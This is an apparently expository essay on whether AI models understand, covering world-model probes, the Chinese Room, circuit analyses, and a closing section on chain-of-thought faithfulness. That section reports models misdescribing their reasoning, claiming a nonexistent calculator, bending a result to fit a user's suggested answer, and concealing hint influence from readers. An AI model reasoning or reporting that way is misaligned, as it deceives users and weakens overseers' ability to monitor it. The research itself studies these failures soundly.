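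All three models can state Newton's law when asked, but they failed to apply it where nobody had named it. The test was small, and the researchers could not fine-tune these models or run the full probe on them. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

### Whether the test damaged what it measured

In February 2026, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning had erased the physics Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network's weights unchanged. They recorded the numbers inside one of its later layers while it processed an orbit, and looked for a fixed weighted sum of those numbers that matched the force. In 50 tests under conditions outside the training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force,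 compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so fitting a weighted sum does not by itself explain the 0.91.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a network had already learned. On a simulated supernova that every network predicted badly, no readout reached a correlation above about 0.2, but a fully fine-tuned network reached 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that it had learned the answer during fine-tuning.

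Their case against the orbit result is only partly convincing. They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. That is true of the test on our own solar system, but according to Vafa and colleagues, the systems used to find the force laws had stars of many different masses. The readout was also less accurate on the real planets. Its correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its values for Uranus were off by about 70 per cent. The formula that symbolic regression found for the readout contained 1/r² plus a leftover function of distance and star mass.

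A deeper difficulty is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues had made this point about readouts in general: many quantities may be readable from the same internal numbers, and the readout doesn't show which of them the network relies on. The two results are therefore compatible, because information about the force may be present in the network but play little part in how it learns a new task. In Woodward's terms, the readout establishes a correlation, like the one between a barometer reading and the weather. Finding out what the network uses would require changing the internal numbers and seeing how its predictions change.

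### Two positions or a hundred

Also in February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the network had missed Newton's law. They attributed the failure partly to the rounding of coordinates to 7,000 values. The network started with an unrelated random code for each value, so it had to learn from data which values are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

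Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some random noise added so that small errors would not build up. The remaining difference came from how many past positions the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network that receives just two positions therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler would have.

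The readouts matched this reasoning. With two positions, R², the share of the variation that a readout accounts for, was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. With a hundred, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. As in the two-factor example, the model closer to the explanation made the worse forecasts. The networks with longer histories predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

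Internò and colleagues count a correlation of 0.91 as a success, but that corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues regard an R² of 0.9 as capturing the force only partially. The numbers aren't strictly comparable because the experiments used different data. Still, part of the dispute over the original network is about how accurate its internal force must be to count as a success.

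Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newtonian mechanics, and they knew which quantities to look for. Their work therefore does not show that a transformer will find Newton's law unaided. All their orbits also had the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in radically new situations.

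### The case for prediction alone

Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for prediction and that science needs them only for that. Andreas Osiander gave an early statement of this view in the unsigned preface he added to Copernicus's book in 1543. He wrote that astronomical hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with observation. Van Fraassen holds the milder view that a theory may be true but only has to be right about what people can observe.

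Newton's law of gravitation, the standard example of an explanation, gives instrumentalists a good argument. Huygens and Leibniz complained that the law gave no account of how the sun could pull on a planet across empty space, and Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity. To some of its first readers, the law was only a formula that worked. Every explanation stops somewhere, and instrumentalists see no harm in stopping at the predictions.

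For many decisions, good prediction is enough. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues contrast a person deciding whether to take an umbrella with one deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision depends only on whether it will rain, so a barometer is good enough, but the rain dance decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

An instrumentalist can accommodate the rain dance too, by treating the result of an intervention as one more thing to predict. A model that got every possible intervention right would give Woodward most of what he asks for, and the remaining dispute would largely be about whether a person needs to see how the answers are related. In practice, nobody can test every intervention, so people need some reason to trust a model beyond the cases they have checked. Newton's law has often provided one. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier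 used it to calculate the position of an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Someone who had only fitted an ellipse to the orbit of Uranus would have known that the planet was off course, but not where to look for another planet.

Predictive systems also leave part of the work of science to people. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) acknowledges that networks such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, often succeed without an explicit theory. But he adds that people generally supply the problem, data and measure of success, and that such a system doesn't necessarily form explanatory hypotheses or design decisive experiments.

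Some phenomena may have no short explanation. A counting argument shows that this is possible. Data about a subject can be written as a string of n bits, and a description counts as short if it is at least ten bits shorter than the string. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ such descriptions for 2ⁿ strings, so fewer than one string in 512 has a short description. Data about nature are not random strings, and physics has found many short laws. But the shape of a protein or the price of a house may depend on thousands of small influences that no brief account could capture, and then an opaque model that predicts well might be the best anyone can have.

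It is hard to know when a subject has no short explanation. Chaitin proved that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which we cannot use them to prove that any particular string has no shorter description. A long, unsuccessful search for a short explanation is evidence that none exists, but a proof may be out of reach.

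## Whether correct answers show that a machine understands

Teachers set exams because they take good answers as evidence of understanding. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines similarly. If a machine answered typed questions so well that a questioner couldn't tell it from a person, he saw no good reason to deny that it thinks, since people too can judge one another's thinking only by behaviour. This is an inference to the best explanation. When a system correctly answers a wide range of questions, including new ones, the most likely reason is that it understands the subject.

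The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle made the classic objections to the idea that correct answers show understanding. Block described a machine that would answer perfectly for a reason other than understanding. Searle argued that no computer program could produce understanding just by running, however well it performed.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters, and he matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese, since in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs one.

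He later set out the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them contents.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The room is there to support the third premise.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only the processor, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, leaves room for this reply by allowing the thing that understands to be a person, a machine or an entire organisation. Searle responded to the systems reply that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

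Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese even though the English speaker doesn't. This sounds strange, but the scenario is strange too. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion calculations for each word or piece of a word, and a person doing one per second would need over 6,000 years to finish them. Intuitions about whether there would be understanding in such a room are therefore weak evidence either way.

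According to the robot reply, the symbols in the room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" could depend on actual hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man in the room could move the robot's arm without knowing it. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbols alone are not enough. But if a symbol's meaning depends partly on its causal links to things outside, the man's ignorance proves little, because he sees only the part of the system inside the room.

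If Searle is right, no test of performance could reveal understanding, because the room passes them all.

### The lookup table

In 1981, Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought it would have no intelligence at all, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

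A table of all the sums of two whole numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries, because there are 10¹⁰ such numbers, counting zero. At 35 bits per answer, it would fill more than 400 million one-terabyte drives. The rule "add each column from the right and carry" fits on one line. Allowing an eleventh digit makes the table a hundred times longer, but the rule stays the same.

A system's size is therefore evidence about how it produces its answers. A language model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. Even if it stored nothing but sums of two ten-digit numbers, it could hold only about one in 200 million of them. If it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be calculating in some way. This inference requires a range of possible questions too large to store, which many exams don't have.

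Compactness also doesn't show which calculation the system does or whether it understands why the method works. Many children can carry a one when adding without knowing what it stands for. Compactness doesn't answer Searle's objection either, since that applies to a one-line rule as much as to a thousand-page rule book.

### Form and meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text has nothing to learn meaning from, because it encounters only form. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the link between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

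"Climbing towards NLU" describes two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk well. Then one islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks and can't work out a useful answer, so it is found out, unlike the man in the Chinese Room.

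Today's language models give sensible advice about bears, but they were trained on far more text about bears than two islanders could send each other. Many were also trained on images. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn meaning from data that include more than form, so the strict version of their argument no longer covers many leading systems.

The main reply is that linguistic form contains more about meaning than it seems to. On one family of theories, much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. To have the concept of a bachelor, for example, a person must connect it to being a man and being unmarried, and text records many such connections.

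An experiment with the board game Othello, described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), supports this reply. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Yet a separate program could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal numbers, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered those numbers to change the colour of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The first readouts from the orbit-predicting network were not tested with this kind of intervention.

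So form alone can be enough to reconstruct the structure of whatever produced it. But nothing in the Othello network connects its 64 squares to discs on a table, and any other game with the same structure would fit equally well. A narrower version of Bender and Koller's argument therefore still holds, in which text can supply the structure but something else has to determine what the structure is about.

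### Defining a concept and using it

An examiner can't ask about everything, so exams rely on a few telling questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the right interpretation of a concept. If machines misunderstand in ways that people never do, a machine can answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

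As their keystone, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to judge examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit others. The models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, and failed about 40 per cent of the producing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The published rate for judging examples is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

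In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said the word didn't rhyme. To measure how common such conflicts were, the researchers had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and later judge them. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and below 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

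A definition is probably not a keystone even for people, since students often recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and added correctly judged examples to the keystone, but performance on further questions improved only modestly. However, they didn't have a group of people do the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of the tasks also leave room for disagreement. For the psychological concepts, experts labelled 40 Reddit posts, and a model that disagrees with them about whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy hasn't necessarily misunderstood the concept.

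The researchers also ran an automated test, in which models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not grade that answer as correct. Across all the models, about 31 per cent of the grades were wrong in this way. But this test and the self-contradiction test rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 had the best score on the automated test and nearly the worst on the self-contradiction test, while Gemini 2.0 had the worst score on the automated test and one of the better scores on the self-contradiction test. If both tests measured a single quality, understanding, their results should agree better.

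All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the rates are out of date. But whatever the rates, a test designed around human mistakes is good evidence about a machine only if the machine makes similar mistakes.

### A map of Manhattan

Near-perfect scores can also come from a test that is too easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

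In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, each written as a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks' next turns were legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. The researchers then tested whether the networks were consistent. Two routes that end at the same intersection must allow the same continuations, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. A map reconstructed from the networks' output had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, performance collapsed. They concluded that the networks had produced good routes from an incoherent map of the city.

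In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas report finding a good map inside one of these networks, which had trained on random walks through the city instead of efficient routes. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited those numbers to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to its goal. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

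Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns mainly to errors in how the network represents its position. Its internal codes for different intersections overlap. Late in a ride and far from the goal, the signal for the true position weakens, and the code for another intersection can override it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so position errors explain some of the detour failures but probably not all.

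The original verdict is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the two that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the same readout worked for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and the networks completed almost no detours. Similar failures therefore had different causes, and only examining the networks' internals could distinguish them. Behaviour can wrongly suggest that the random disc-dropping program knows the board, or that the random-walk network has no map.

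### A circuit that adds on a circle

In the best-known case of researchers working out how a network gets its answers, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13.

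There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It had over 200,000 weights, so its size didn't rule out a lookup table of answers. At first it did memorise, and it soon got every training sum right but most others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

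Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network works in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With k = 1, 55 sits at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and adding these values:
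   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
   The total in the example is 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is where 13 sits. Going round the circle takes care of subtracting 113.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

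The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. With k = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2. The answer 21 nearly ties with 13 at frequency 14, but scores only about 1.4 across all five.

The researchers checked this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised its error, while removing everything else lowered it. They also found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Training included a penalty on large weights, which then cleared out the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar three-stage account for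 two-layer networks.

The network answered the training sums perfectly both when it was memorising and when it was calculating, so its score on them could not show which it was doing. Different ways of calculating can also produce the same score. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which changes to the training settings produced different circuits for this task.

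### What a mechanism shows

Knowing the circuit gives people a more direct reason to expect correct answers to untested sums than a long record of correct answers does. Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that the circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unifies thousands of separate facts under one true principle and applies that principle to new cases.

A mechanical clock makes it hard to accept that the network understands arithmetic. If someone sets the hour hand to 9 and winds it forward five hours, it points to 2. The clock adds by rotation, as the network does, and hardly anyone thinks the clock understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a clockmaker put the principle into the clock, whereas the network arrived at it by compressing examples. The two did come about differently, but it is less clear why that should affect what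 either understands now.

The network also can't work out how an answer would change under a different modulus. Someone who understands modular addition can say that 55 + 71 becomes 14 if the modulus changes to 112. The network has no input for the modulus, and the number 113 is built into its angles. If understanding is roughly defined to include knowing what would change under different conditions, the network has very little understanding at most.

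Beckmann and Queloz describe this limit by calling the network's competence "crystallized", since it stopped developing when training ended. They contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. Fluid understanding is usually tested with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They report that language models typically have difficulty with this, but that is no longer true of the original puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5 per cent on them. The result is good evidence against the claim that models can only apply rules fixed in training, though a score does not show how the model found the rules.

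Larger models are much harder to analyze. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyze a tiny network that did one task with one circuit, and in big models researchers tend to find several mechanisms working at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, it uses several mechanisms, none of which is the method taught in school. One estimates the total at roughly 92, while others compute the last digit, 5, or the last two digits, 95, and together they produce 95.

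Beckmann and Queloz call the mechanisms inside a model a "motley mix". Some are general, some are crude shortcuts, and some are plain memory. The better ones don't always determine the answer. In one set of experiments, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but when the premises were implausible, other mechanisms overrode it and the model became less likely to accept a valid argument. Finding a good circuit therefore shows that a model can work something out properly, but not that it did so for a particular answer.

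### Two graded accounts, and a system that proves theorems

Because of this mixture, some recent philosophers treat machine understanding as a matter of degree. Freeborn holds that a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target.
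- The system can use the model to derive at least approximate answers about the property.

A lookup table is at the bottom of this scale. Freeborn proposes locating a system on the scale by changing features that shouldn't matter and checking whether its answers stay right. He thinks today's networks often understand their targets, but in a "fractured" way, through many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

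Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding, according to what a system's internal mechanisms do. The table gives their main example of each tier. The last column extends the tiers to a system that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof that a checking program accepts.

| Tier | Example from existing networks | What a theorem prover would need |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | In Claude 3 Sonnet, one internal feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures | One internal feature for "prime number" across different wordings and notations |
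| State-of-the-world understanding | The Othello network keeps track of the board | A running record of which assumptions are in force and what remains to be proved |
| Principled understanding | The modular-addition circuit | A general method of proof that works on theorems unlike those in its training data |

Accepted proofs alone don't establish any of this. A very short program could list every string of symbols in order of length and print the first one that the checker accepts as a proof of a given statement. Given unlimited time, it would prove every provable statement without memorising anything. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so the program would need an impossible amount of time, much as Block's table would need an impossible amount of space. A prover that finds long, new proofs within days must be avoiding almost all the dead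 ends, which is fairly good evidence that it has learned something about the structure of mathematics.

Freeborn's test would help to show how much a prover understands. Renaming the variables in a theorem or reordering its assumptions shouldn't affect whether the prover succeeds. If someone removes an assumption that the theorem needs, a system with a good model of the subject might produce a counterexample, while one that had only learned what such proofs usually look like might keep submitting near-copies of the old proof.

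Freeborn's account also requires deciding where the system ends. He counts a routine as part of the system only if it is fixed in advance and runs automatically during normal operation. By that standard, a proof checker that the prover consults as it works is part of the system, and some of the credit for avoiding errors goes to the prover and checker together. A mathematician who picks the one good proof out of a thousand bad ones is not part of the system. If the prover is a language model, Freeborn would first ask whether it understands language, which he thinks is a separate question from whether it thereby understands anything else.

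For Beckmann and Queloz, whether a machine understands could vary from one line of a proof to the next. A prover might recall one lemma word for word, guess another step because it resembles steps in other proofs, and reach a third by a general method. The checker would accept all three, and the proof would be equally valid however the system found them.

### Understanding without consciousness

None of these tests detects conscious experience, and most of the arguments don't depend on whether a machine has it. Block's lookup-table argument is about intelligence. Freeborn states that an internal model can be about its target without conscious awareness, and Beckmann and Queloz define their tiers of understanding by what internal mechanisms do. On either account, a theorem prover could understand number theory even if it had no conscious experience.

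Searle linked understanding to consciousness. In later work he argued that a mental state is genuinely about something only if it could in principle become conscious, and he thought consciousness depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. On his view, a machine without consciousness could not understand anything, though he allowed that an artificial machine with the right causal powers might.

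The philosopher David Bourget connected grasping, an idea Strevens had left unexplained, to consciousness. In a 2017 paper he considered someone completely colour-blind who correctly believes that ripe tomatoes are red. This person can draw many of the right conclusions from that belief, but seems not to grasp it fully. Bourget concluded that conscious experience explains grasping a proposition better than the ability to draw inferences does. The example is persuasive for colour, where the missing experience is easy to name. It is harder to say what experience someone would be missing if they could derive, apply and vary the proof that 37 divides all the keypad numbers.

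## Whether a machine's account of its own reasoning is true

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word. It gave 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Those steps are correct arithmetic, but the researchers had traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model had not worked that way (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

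The calculation runs along parallel routes. One estimates the total at about 92 from the rough sizes of the two numbers. Another uses a memorised addition fact, in which features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The memorised fact gives the final 5 in 95, and the estimate gives the 9, because 95 is closer to 92 than any other number ending in 5. No step on these routes corresponds to carrying the one.

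The two methods would go wrong in different ways. A child who forgets to carry gets 85. A bad estimate could give 85 or 105, depending on whether it was too low or too high, and someone who believed the model's account would have no reason to expect 105.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide. Nothing in training forces the model's description to match how it adds. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the calculation, so the researchers could have missed something. However, they tested the memorised entry in another task that used it. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8.

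The reply about carrying is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got that answer.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku described its method after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought. A language model's own words become part of its input, so these written steps can affect the answer, which a later account can't do. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful than a later account, though it may still not be.

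The Anthropic researchers traced some short examples. Haiku computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step in a problem that required the square root of 0.64, as its text indicated. In a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, its text described using a calculator, but it had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

They then asked it to multiply this cosine by 5, and told it that the user had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Haiku changed the cosine to fit. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader with only a rough idea of it might not have noticed the error.

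*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes reasoning made up to fit an answer from text that a model needs to reach its answer but that doesn't describe what it computes. Researchers can look for the second kind by cutting or altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the text, but the text may still misdescribe the calculation.

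### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's computation on even a short prompt takes hours, so most researchers measure faithfulness using only prompts and outputs. Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to their prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that the cues shifted models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning.

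Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a version with multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, say A.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, say C. One hint reports that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It excludes answers that the hint didn't influence.

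The best-known figures on how often models acknowledge what influenced their answers come from Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, they found that when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of a faithful one.

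Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young then judged the reasoning with two automated methods. One used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Faithfulness rate, judged by the pipeline (%) | Faithfulness rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
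|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is thus 39, 75 or 95 per cent, depending on the study and the judge. Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones, which may have made models more likely to mention them, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge also affects the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the pipeline is the judge and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is.

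Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as acknowledging the hint. For the professor hint, the pipeline classified 97 per cent of the reasoning as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 54 per cent as faithful. The pipeline accepted any chain of thought with a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor. A chain of thought that mentions the professor, presents its working as independent and then reaches the professor's answer would pass the phrase search, but arguably shouldn't count as faithful.

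Claude Sonnet 4 found the lowest rate, 35.5 per cent, for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and the highest, 79.4 per cent, for a hint that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young had expected subtle hints to go unmentioned most often, but social pressure was a better predictor than subtlety.

People often see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a reader who sees only the final answer can miss the hint's role.

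### Measurements on newer models

The hint results carry over to more recent models when the hints are simple. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. When hints were complex enough to require reasoning, undisclosed use fell to near the chance level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed it. A model that has to reason about a hint in order to use it apparently tends to do so in its written text, where people can see it.

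This study also improves on the simple method by subtracting the rate at which a model picks the hinted answer without any hint. A model's answers can vary between runs, so without this correction, a change unrelated to the hint would look like evidence of an unfaithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because both the answers and the explanations vary between runs. This variation is a good reason to distrust a verdict on any single explanation, but a weaker objection to averages that cover thousands of cases and allow for chance.

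The choice of judge also affects the measured rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a second judge gave higher rates than the first for every model, although the two ranked the models similarly.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and argues differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

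No agreed figure exists for how faithfully the newest models report their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's reports on its latest models show some unfaithful reasoning in all of them, but less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that this model is less faithful than its predecessor in some scenarios. So the problem does not necessarily go away as models get better.

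### Whether the account predicts the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests depend on a weakness that better models are losing. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For instance, if a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, that explanation should help an observer predict the model's answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

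They had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Five predictor models, some of them also among the 18, then tried to predict each model's answers to related questions, with and without the explanations. They measured the benefit as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.3. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations therefore contained information about how the models would behave, though most of the errors remained. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently.

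Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though either answer would look principled to someone who saw only one of them.

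They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, to test whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that another model's lack. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. So a model's explanations do seem to contain some such information, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from an unrelated model that had seen only the question and the answer.

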